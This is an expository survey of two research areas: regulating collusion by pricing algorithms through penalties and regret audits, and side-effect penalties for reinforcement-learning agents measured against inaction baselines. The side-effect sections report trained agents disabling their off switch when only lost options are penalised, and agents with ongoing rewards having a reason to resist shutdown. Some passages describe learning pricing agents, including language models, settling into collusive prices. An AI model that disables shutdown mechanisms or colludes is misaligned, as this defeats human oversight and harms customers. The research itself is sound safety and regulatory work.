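Without the penalty, the Nash price is the only common price that neither firm can gain by changing alone. With the penalty, the same is true of a range of lower prices. In Calvano and colleagues' market with 100 customers, let ρ be 20. If both firms charge 1.40, raising the price by one cent earns a firm about 8 cents more profit but adds 10 cents in penalty, so neither firm changes its price. This holds for every common price from 1.38 to 1.473.

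Above the Nash price, the penalty does not change a firm's incentive to undercut. A firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level of 1.925 to 1.66 still raises its profit from 33.7 to about 41. The penalty falls on the firm that stayed at 1.925, because its price is now above the average.

When the game is repeated, the penalty can even make collusion easier. Suppose the firms hold the monopoly price by threatening to return to the Nash price forever if anyone undercuts. This works if each firm values the next round at least

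(41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

times as much as the present one, and ρ doesn't appear in the condition. But the penalty also makes a common price of 1.38 stable, where each firm earns only 18.2. If the firms threaten to drop to that price instead, the required value falls to about 0.32.

### Why simulated profits fell anyway

The penalty sharply reduced collusion in simulations from a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues. They trained two Q-learning platforms, each of which set one price for buyers and another for sellers. Buyers and sellers also cared how many others used the same platform. The study tested the penalty in two markets where these network effects were strong, one where users valued others on their own side and one where they valued those on the opposite side.

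Without a penalty, the collusion index, computed from profits, was above 0.7 in both markets. It fell to about 0.3 when ρ reached roughly 0.2 in the first market and 0.3 in the second. Platforms without network effects had an index of 0.3 with no penalty. At high values of ρ the index could drop below zero, meaning the platforms earned less than they would under competition.

In the single-round calculation, a strong penalty can hold prices below the Nash level, which may explain the negative values. The calculation doesn't explain the fall from 0.7 to 0.3. The way the agents learn might explain it, but the study doesn't test this.

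Early in training, the platforms choose their prices almost at random. If the rival's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lowest price L and a highest price H, a platform that charges p expects to pay

(ρ/4) · (p − L)²/(H − L)

on that side of the market. This is zero at the lowest price and largest at the highest. While both platforms are experimenting, the penalty therefore works like a tax on high prices, even though two platforms that charged the same high price would pay nothing. Their tables record lower values for high prices, and the platforms may settle on something cheaper before they discover that they can avoid the penalty by moving together. The 2026 proof by Chica and colleagues makes this plausible, because it shows that early experience can decide which price Q-learning agents lock in.

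The platforms in the 2024 study also discounted the future heavily, valuing each round at only 0.05 times the one before. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the threat of a permanent return to the Nash price could sustain an index of 0.7 only if firms valued the next round at about 0.17 times the current one or more. The threshold will differ in a market with network effects, but that threat probably didn't sustain the platforms' high profits. The profits may have come from incomplete learning, which a penalty during training could disrupt.

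Price cycles may have helped too. In three markets without a penalty and with weaker or no network effects, over 80% of runs ended with prices that kept cycling. Whenever the platforms' prices differ during a cycle, the platform with the higher price would pay the penalty. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could apply the penalty only after the agents have stopped exploring. If the penalty works mainly by shaping their early experience, it should have much less effect when applied this late.

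If learning is the explanation, the result may not hold for agents that start with some knowledge of markets. A language model that tends to match its competitor's price would often incur little or no penalty. In Garra's runs without a regulator, the two agents' prices usually moved together.

Chica and colleagues recommend setting ρ so that the collusion index reaches a tolerable level, and note that the right value depends on the market. But the index measures profits relative to the Nash level, so a regulator choosing ρ this way has to know the competitive outcome, which is the problem the market average was supposed to avoid.

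### When competition raises the price

The methods above assume that collusion raises prices. The 2024 study also includes a market where collusion raises prices for buyers but not for sellers. Both groups want more buyers and fewer sellers on their platform, with buyers disliking sellers much as viewers dislike advertisements. Once the effects between the two sides are strong enough, competing platforms charge sellers more than colluding platforms do.

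A likely reason is that each extra seller drives some buyers to the rival platform. Competing platforms therefore keep sellers out by charging them a high price. Colluding platforms have no reason to stop buyers from switching between them, so they can admit more sellers at a lower price.

A penalty for charging sellers more than the Nash price would not apply to the colluding platforms, since they charge less. A penalty for exceeding the market average would discourage either platform from raising its price to sellers, even though competition would raise that price. Chica and colleagues did not test their penalty in this market. A penalty for deviating from the Nash price in either direction would apply to the low price, but the regulator would have to know the Nash price on each side of the market.

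## Auditing a pricing algorithm by regret instead of price

A penalty on high prices needs a benchmark price, which regulators of real markets don't have. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking instead whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competing seller has little to gain this way, but a colluding seller has more because it keeps its price above the level that would be most profitable for it alone.

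When both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market charge the monopoly price, each could earn about 7.5 more profit per 100 customers by undercutting the other, but neither can gain by changing its price if both charge the Nash price. The regulator can tell these cases apart without computing the Nash price.

The regulator also doesn't need to know why prices are high. Chica and colleagues point out that tests for punishment can miss Q-learning agents that have locked in a high price without it. Those agents still give up the profit they could earn by undercutting.

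### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the profit a seller gave up. Best-in-hindsight regret compares its actual profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged. If σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, then over T rounds

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) · Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

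where pₜ is the price charged in round t and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have brought in that round.

An example from Hartline and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys whichever is the better deal, or neither. Under competition the prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers collude. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The table gives seller 1's profit per 100 buyers at four prices.

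| Seller 1's price | From the 25 low-value buyers | From the other 75 | From all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.00 (charged) | 10.84 | 12.84 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 17.73 | 17.73 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 17.11 | 17.11 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 15.80 (charged) | 15.80 |

Seller 1 earned 2.00 + 15.80 = 17.80. The best single price would have earned 17.73, so the seller's best-in-hindsight regret is slightly below zero, and the seller would pass an audit based on that measure. But if it had charged 0.52 wherever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 19.73, so its calibrated regret is 1.93. The seller's use of two prices shows that it can tell the groups apart, and calibrated regret measures how well it priced for each.

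If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. This is a looser version of a Nash equilibrium in which prices can move together, as hotel prices do when every hotel knows it is a weekday. Hartline and colleagues treat such outcomes as competitive. They argue that regulators can fairly demand low calibrated regret because known algorithms achieve it no matter what rivals do.

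### The audit step by step

In every round, the seller records the probability its algorithm assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the resulting sales.

The regulator then uses a propensity-score estimate of what the seller would have sold at other prices. For each round, it divides the sales by the probability of the price charged and counts zero sales at every other price. Suppose a seller charges 0.60 with a probability of 10% and sells to 34% of buyers at that price. In 1,000 rounds, it charges 0.60 about 100 times and makes about 34 sales. Dividing each sale by 0.10 gives a total of about 340, which is what the seller would have sold by charging 0.60 every time.

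The regulator needs the seller's cost to calculate profits from sales, but it knows only a range. It calculates the calibrated regret for every cost in the range and uses the cost that gives the lowest regret. This cost, called the plausible cost, is the one most favourable to the seller.

Finally, the regulator adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target regret. The margin is larger when the seller rarely tried some prices, so a seller can't pass by keeping uninformative records.

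The audit is reliable if the number of rounds is at least

2 · ln(2k²/ε) · (k · p̄/r)² · (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of price levels, p̄ the highest price, r the target regret, m the smallest probability the seller gives to any price, and ε the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. Halving the target regret quadruples the number of rounds. Adding price levels is even more expensive, because each price is then usually tried less often.

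Hartline and colleagues show how to adapt an algorithm that experiments too little. In a small share of rounds, the seller ignores the algorithm and picks a price at random. If the highest price is 1 and the seller does this in 1% of rounds, the random pricing adds at most 0.01 to the regret. With ten price levels, m is then 0.001. For a target regret of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 17 trillion rounds. Doubling the number of price levels multiplies the number of rounds by about 19.

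These are worst-case guarantees, so an audit may work with far less data. Still, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the data requirement is large, and they consider the audit best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

### The inferred cost takes the place of the competitive price

The regulator no longer estimates a competitive price, but it still has to infer a cost and estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged. An older test, from Hespanhol and Aswani's *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020), also fits unknown quantities to the data. It chooses the demand curves that make two firms' prices look as competitive as possible, then checks whether the remaining gaps resemble small mistakes. That test requires both firms' prices and an assumed form for demand,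 whereas Hartline and colleagues use only one seller's records and assume only that sales don't rise with the price.

The inferred cost can hide collusion. The table shows what happens when both firms charge the same price in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the true unit cost is 1.00.

| Price both firms charge | Profit each gives up per 100 customers | Cost at which that price would be each firm's best |
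|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.563 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 1.60 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 7.5 | 1.53 |

If the regulator accepts costs up to 1.10, both firms can charge 1.563 and show no regret. The highest cost the regulator accepts therefore sets the highest price it will tolerate. The baseline also depends on the prices being audited, because a higher price leads the regulator to infer a higher cost, up to that limit. If the limit is below the true cost, a firm that is competing can fail the audit.

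Firms have some room to overprice even when the regulator knows their exact cost, because profit changes little near its peak. At a price of 1.60, each firm gives up less than 2% of its profit, though its price is almost 13 cents above the Nash price. A regulator that tolerates that much regret would miss the overcharge.

In 2025 Hartline and colleagues showed that a seller using Q-learning can benefit from the inferred cost without deception. They simulated the market with unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20 in 100 runs of a million rounds each. The programs used their true costs, but most pairs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. A regulator with a regret threshold of 0.006 who considered a cost of 0.30 possible would have cleared seller 1.

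That comparison leaves out the margin for sampling error. The programs experimented in only 1% of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the audit's formula would give a margin of about 150. No sale could bring in more than 0.95. With the margin included, seller 1 would have failed the audit, but so would any competing seller that experimented as little.

Hartline and colleagues propose addressing the cost problem by investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry. A platform that supplies pricing software could also log the costs that sellers enter. Sellers could deliberately act as if their costs were higher, which the researchers regard as a problem that regulators already face with human sellers.

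They concede that sellers can also pass the audit by ignoring what they know. In the earlier example, seller 1 could charge every buyer 0.52 and have no calibrated regret, because its prices would not reveal that it can recognise low-value buyers. Those buyers would be priced out, even though the seller would earn more by charging them 0.30.

### Sellers that avoid some prices

The 2024 audit requires a seller to give every price some probability in every round. Many competing sellers would fail on this requirement alone. For example, a shop may charge 2.99 but never 3.00.

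The 2025 version fills these gaps with the highest sales the records allow. Sales don't rise with the price, so sales at an untried price can't exceed those at the next lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the regulator assumes that every customer would have bought. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic calibrated regret, which is the highest regret consistent with the data.

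The audit now poses little risk to the shop that never charges 3.00. If 40% of customers buy at 2.99, the regulator assumes that 40% would also buy at 3.00, which adds at most 0.4 cents of regret per customer.

A seller that hardly experiments still fails. Suppose seller 1 only ever charges 0.60 while its rival charges 0.65. It sells to 34% of buyers and earns 0.17 per buyer. Charging 0.50 would have earned it less than 0.01 more. But the regulator has to assume that everyone would have bought at 0.55, for a profit of 0.45, and that 34% would have bought at 0.95. To pass, a seller has to try prices across the whole range.

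Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably catch sellers with high regret. The new version also makes it easier to audit sellers that don't record their probabilities. If the algorithm changes slowly, the regulator can estimate those probabilities from how often the seller charged each price in recent rounds.

### How a rival can lead a learning seller to high prices

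An audit based on best-in-hindsight regret would be simpler, and the example with low-value buyers counts against it only when a seller has private information. The 2025 paper shows that this audit would also miss collusion when neither seller has private information. This happens because many standard learning algorithms nearly always choose the option with the best total so far, and a rival can exploit that.

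Hartline (2026) explains this in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* with an abstract game between a leader and a learner, in which the learner has three options. While the leader makes its first move, options A, B and C would earn the learner 0.1, −1 and 0 per round. While it makes its second move, they would earn −1, 1 and 0. Suppose the leader makes the first move for 500 rounds and then the second for another 500. The table shows the total each option would have earned by the end.

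| After round | A | B | C | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Has chosen A |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Switches to C |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Has stayed with C |

In the last 450 rounds, B would have earned the learner 1 per round, but B's total had not yet made up for the first half. The leader earns 2 per round over the same period, or 900 altogether. Against an opponent that always gave its best response, no fixed strategy would earn the leader more than zero.

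A learner with low calibrated regret avoids the trap because it keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it chose C. In that record B is ahead from the start, so the learner soon switches to B, and the leader then loses 2 per round.

Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which demand doesn't change and neither seller has private information. One seller uses an exploitable learning algorithm, and its rival leads it to high prices. Both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds, and both earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium. Yet both sellers' best-in-hindsight regret shrinks to zero, so an audit based on it would clear them. The result shows that such a market exists but doesn't establish that it is common.

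### Objections and replies

Low calibrated regret protects a seller from exploitation in this way, but it doesn't guarantee low prices if only one seller has it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, study a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, costs are zero and the monopoly price is 1. One seller's algorithm has low calibrated regret. Its rival draws prices from a fixed distribution, so it can't react to the other seller's prices or make threats. The average price still ends up close to the monopoly price, at about 0.74 or higher in their numerical results.

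For example, suppose the rival never charges less than 0.37, and for any higher price p below 1, it charges more than p with probability 0.37/p. The learning seller then earns about 0.37 per round at any price between 0.37 and 1. A small adjustment to the rival's distribution makes a price just below 1 the learning seller's best choice. The rival then undercuts the seller in most rounds and also earns about 0.37 per round, so customers pay about 0.74 on average.

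This is hard to reconcile with the view that collusion requires threats. In *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), the economist Mallesh Pai says that regulators find it very hard to object to prices without a threat or an agreement to point to.

Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the rival. In the calculation above, the rival could earn almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less than the learning seller, so its regret is about 0.6. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that prices become competitive when both sellers have low calibrated regret. Any seller can comply on its own, but customers are protected only if the regulator also audits that seller's rivals.

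Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, describe collusion that might pass even if the regulator audits every bidder. In the auction they study, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bid varies in ways that public information doesn't explain. If these variations move together across bidders, the highest bid is lower on average, although each bidder's own record looks normal. For example, if two bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they are always equal.

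Such bidders have calibrated regret, but honest bidders with the same unexplained variation have at least as much, so a threshold loose enough to pass the honest bidders also passes the colluders. Xu and colleagues checked this comparison in simulations and left the general case as a conjecture. The comparison also assumes that the variation in honest bids is noise and not a good response to private information.

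Bids can be correlated even if the bidders don't communicate, because two copies of one language model may vary in similar ways. In simulated auctions with 20 models, the unexplained parts of the bids had a weak correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and almost none between different models. Hartline and colleagues argued in 2024 that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices, since competing sellers all respond to the same demand.

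Another objection is that the audit judges how sellers choose prices, while customers care about the prices themselves. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that high prices harm consumers regardless of the algorithm that produces them. Sellers can also fail the audit by charging too little. Garra's agents with the undercutting prompt charged less than the Nash price on average, so they could have earned more by charging more. They would have regret unless the regulator considered a cost below 1.00 plausible. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who price badly will fail, but they don't consider this a serious drawback, because good algorithms are readily available and a seller that wants to maximise profit has no business reason to use a bad one.

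## Penalties for departing from what inaction would have produced

The designer of a household robot can't list every possible harm in advance. A reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't penalise breaking a vase in the way, and a reward for removing a computer virus doesn't penalise deleting the user's files. Researchers call such unnecessary damage a side effect. Between 2018 and 2021, several of them worked on a general remedy, penalising an agent for making the world different from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

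### Three baseline states

Suppose a robot moves a chair at 10:00 and a cup at 10:01 while a candle burns on the table. After the second move, a penalty could compare the room with any of three baselines.

| Baseline | Chair | Cup | Candle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (the room as the robot first found it) | Old place | Old place | Full height |
| Inaction (the robot has done nothing from the start) | Old place | Old place | Partly burnt |
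| Stepwise inaction (the robot has done nothing at the latest step only) | New place | Old place | Partly burnt |

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot is penalized for the candle as well as the chair and the cup. With the inaction baseline, it is penalized for the chair and the cup for as long as they stay in their new places. With the stepwise baseline, it is penalized once for each move.

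In a simulated world, "doing nothing" is usually a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed the comparison with inaction in 2017, and according to Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, they meant a world in which nobody had ever turned the system on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because an idle robot still takes up space and people may react to it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna named the lack of a clear definition of inaction as one obstacle to using these penalties outside simulations.

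### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent has to push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushes, it ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. The measure therefore gives the same maximum penalty for pushing the box to the right, where the agent could still move it, as for pushing it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck.

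Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline state. In a world without chance, let R(x; y) be γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y. If it can't get there, R is 0. With γ = 1, it matters only whether the agent can reach a state, and with γ = 0.99, distance matters too. For an actual state s, a baseline state s′ and a world with N states, the measure is

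d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The measure d is the average loss of reachability. For example, a room with four places for the agent to stand and two vases, each whole or broken, has 16 states. With γ = 1 and both vases whole, the agent can reach all 16. After breaking one vase it can reach only 8, so d is 8/16, or 0.5. After breaking both it can reach only 4, so d is 12/16, or 0.75.

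Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the penalty for taking action a in state s as

(λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here n is the number of goals, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could still get on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the no-op, so the formula uses the stepwise baseline. Suppose one goal is to put flowers in the vase and the other is to reach the far wall. Taking a shortcut through the vase lowers the first value from 0.90 to 0 and raises the second from 0.80 to 0.85. The penalty counts both changes, even though the second is an improvement, and comes to λ · (0.90 + 0.05)/2, or 0.475λ.

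The designer's true goal doesn't have to be in the set of goals. Turner and his colleagues reason that if an action leaves many arbitrary goals as achievable as before, it probably does the same for the true one.

### Interference and offsetting

In the 2018 sushi test, the starting-state baseline led the agent to take a customer's dish off the conveyor belt. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so it incurs a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call the agent's behaviour interference. Both inaction baselines remove the incentive to interfere, because the customer would also eat the dish if the agent did nothing.

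Offsetting occurs in a second test, in which the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The inaction baseline contains a broken vase, so after the rescue the world differs from the baseline at every remaining step.

The agent can end that difference by putting the vase back on the belt. Suppose γ = 0.99 and breaking the vase would take three steps. States with a broken vase are then 0.99³, or about 0.97, times as reachable as they are from the baseline. The resulting penalty is small, but it continues until the vase breaks. The agent has already collected its reward of 50, so it loses no reward by returning the vase. With γ = 1 and a measure that counts only losses, there is no penalty, since the agent could still break the vase at any time. If the measure also counts gains, there is a penalty even with γ = 1,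 because states with an intact vase are reachable after the rescue but not from the baseline.

The reward made offsetting possible because the agent received it for rescuing the vase, not for the vase being whole. Krakovna said on AXRP that in an earlier version of the test, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward again. She changed the layout so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

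### Which baselines failed

Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure. They added a test in which an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. The table shows which combinations led to the bad behaviour.

| Test and bad behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
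|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the dish away | Failed with relative reachability and attainable utility | Passed | Passed |
| Vase: puts it back on the belt | Passed | Failed with most measures, but passed with relative reachability at γ = 1 if only losses counted | Passed |
| Box: pushes it into the corner | Failed only with the simplest measure | Failed only with the simplest measure | Failed only with the simplest measure |
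| Off switch: disables it | Passed | Failed with relative reachability and attainable utility if only losses counted | Not tested |

The simplest measure passed the sushi test only because the agent can never restore the exact starting state there. It receives the maximum penalty whatever it does, so it gains nothing by taking the dish.

In two of the tests, the penalty caused the bad behaviour. Scores ran from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, but penalties with the wrong baseline reduced both scores to 0. The penalty improved on a score of 0 only in the box test, where the two better measures raised it to nearly 1.

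A badly chosen penalty strength probably doesn't explain the failures, because the researchers tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best. That score reflected the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. Outside a test, a designer would have no such score to choose by, so the successes may be harder to reproduce than the failures.

A penalty that counts only lost options does not deter an agent from disabling its off switch, as the off-switch result shows. If the agent does nothing, it gets shut down and has few options left. Disabling the switch gives it more options, so the penalty does not apply. Penalising gains as well fixes this, but it also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would want.

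### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline passed every test when the researchers paired it with one of the better measures, but only because they had modified it to penalise delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on a belt.

The repair, called an inaction rollout, adds the later states that would follow if the agent stayed idle. In place of R(s; y), the measure uses

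(1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · R(sₖ; y)

where sₖ is the state after k idle steps. Suppose a broken vase makes half of all states unreachable and the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. The steps from the second onward carry a share γ² of the total weight. At γ = 0.99 the penalty for putting the vase on the belt is 0.5 · 0.98, or 0.49, almost as much as for breaking it immediately. An earlier version of attainable utility preservation compared the two futures at a single later step, which was easier to compute but missed anything that happened after that step.

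### When doing nothing is dangerous

A rollout is useful only if the idle agent's future is a sensible standard. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives a car on a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes, so every rollout from the baseline ends in a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

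Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues note that if the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving in the starting state. They regard designing safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

Penalties for departing from an inaction baseline also have a problem in worlds where small causes have large effects. If any movement of the agent eventually changes the weather, then every action leads to a state far from the baseline. A strong penalty would stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one might let it cause real damage, because the penalty can't distinguish harmful changes from meaningless ones. The problem would be worse for an agent that is better at predicting consequences, since it could foresee more of the changes it causes.

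One response is to describe the world in coarser terms, so that the exact position of every raindrop doesn't count. But small actions can still change coarse features such as whether it rains. Distinguishing ordinary rain from a hurricane requires some information about what people care about. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure without such information probably can't be useful, although she had hoped that "low impact" would be easier to specify than human values.

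### The trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting

The 2018 tests seemed to favour the stepwise baseline with rollouts, but two years later some of the same researchers argued against it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to the store. After opening the front door to leave, the agent should close it, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase inside.

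With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the damage. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty.

Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 10, and the time the agent spends closing the door reduces its reward by 1. Suppose also that, with the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the state of the house once, when it gets to the store. The total deductions from its reward are then as follows.

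| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, only losses count | 10 | 11 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses and gains count | 10 | 21 |
| Inaction | 10 | 1 |

Only the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because it compares the house with one where the agent never left and the vase is intact. In the second row, the agent is even penalized for saving the vase, because the result differs from the baseline, where the vase has broken by then.

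Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting, in which the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. People want the agent to close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting out, but not to put the vase back, because rescuing it was the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages both actions, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

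Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to the inaction baseline. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested using the reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the vase test, the agent could receive a reward of 2.5 at every step while the vase is whole, instead of a single reward of 50. It would then lose all later rewards if it put the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues object to this solution on three grounds. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage while it collects the reward. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that is still earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

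The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, said that if an agent invents a cure for cancer, the benefits include everything the patients go on to do, and no designer could put all of that into a reward. Krakovna agreed that this was hard. She mentioned resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, so that the cure becomes part of the new baseline, but she called the idea a bit hacky and said she didn't know the right choice.

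*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline. It gives two reasons, that this baseline penalises the effects of an action only once and that it does not penalise an idle agent, but neither addresses the problem in the door example.

### What the baseline should represent

Part of this disagreement is about the purpose of a baseline. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. For the car, that could mean following the road. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent whatever happens by default, even if the outcome is bad. If a vase would have broken without the agent, they don't consider the break the agent's doing, and the baseline should keep it out of the penalty.

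The default view only requires the designer to say what inaction means. It works for the sushi restaurant, where the designer doesn't need an opinion on whether the customer should eat. It works badly for the car, because inaction leads to a disaster, and comparison with that disaster hides any smaller damage. The safe-policy view handles the car, but it requires the designer to know a safe way to behave in each setting, and designers turned to side-effect penalties because they couldn't write down everything that safe behaviour involves.

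*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure an agent's impact and limit its behaviour, not to judge how well the agent performs. An agent can stay close to its baseline and still perform badly if the baseline is bad.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues also tried to derive a penalty from why side effects matter. Breaking a vase is a problem because someone may want to use it later. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks in the same environment. Each task is to reach some goal state, and all goal states are equally likely.

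On its own, this reward leads to interference. A customer who eats the sushi makes every future task involving the sushi impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. The researchers added a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and an imaginary reference agent that follows it during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent is paid only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps to reach goal i and the reference agent needs n′, the value of that task is

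γ^max(n, n′)

A task has zero value if the reference agent can't complete it, whatever the real agent does. The customer eats the sushi while the reference agent is idle, so the real agent gets no reward for saving it.

With no reward for the current task, the baseline policy is the best policy in any deterministic world, meaning one without chance. An agent can get at most γ^n′ for a future task, because the maximum of n and n′ is at least n′. If it follows the baseline policy, it ends up in the same state as the reference agent, so n equals n′ and it gets exactly γ^n′ for every task. It therefore has no reason to interfere with anything unless its current task requires it. In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which gives that older measure a justification it had lacked.

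The guarantee does not hold when the environment is random. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a customer eats the sushi, and the real and reference agents experience separate random events. If the real agent leaves the sushi alone, the probability that both agents still have it is 0.9 · 0.9, or 0.81. If the real agent hides the sushi from the customer, the probability rises to 0.9, so it has a reason to interfere. The incentive disappears if both agents experience the same random events, because then both have the sushi in 90% of cases whether or not the real agent hides it. The researchers proposed fixing the random events this way, which is possible in a simulation. Krakovna said on AXRP that she didn't know how to do it in the real world.

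The researchers tested two versions of the method on small grids: an exact version that computed how quickly the agent could complete each future task, and an approximate version that estimated this with a neural network. They also tested an agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. The table shows the average number of bad actions per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
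|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The vase test in this table is a different one, in which a vase stands in the agent's path. The exact method with a baseline made no mistakes, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximate version could handle three boxes, but about a third of the damage remained. Its baseline was partly a guess, since the agent learned the effect of a no-op from its own experience and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one.

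The method takes the baseline policy as given. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the right policy isn't obvious in many settings, and they leave the question to later work.

### Tests in SafeLife

Researchers built SafeLife to test agents in larger worlds than small grids with dozens of states. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating or destroying cells for reward, and can easily disrupt green patterns unrelated to its task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described side effects as a large, unsolved problem and said that existing measures needed more research before they could work in worlds of this size.

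Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to the game SafeLife in 2020. The game has billions of states, so they couldn't compute exact values for many auxiliary goals. Instead, they used a single goal, taken from a neural network trained to compress images of the game into one number. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to provide these images, then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal before it started training with the penalty.

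The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the game had run without the agent. It therefore uses the exact inaction baseline, whereas the penalty uses a learned estimate of the difference between each action and a no-op. The table compares two agents trained with PPO, one with the penalty and one without.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
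|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, with more green cells to damage | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, a penalty sometimes increased the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have accidentally helped the agent learn faster. They don't expect a penalty to improve an agent that already plays as well as possible.

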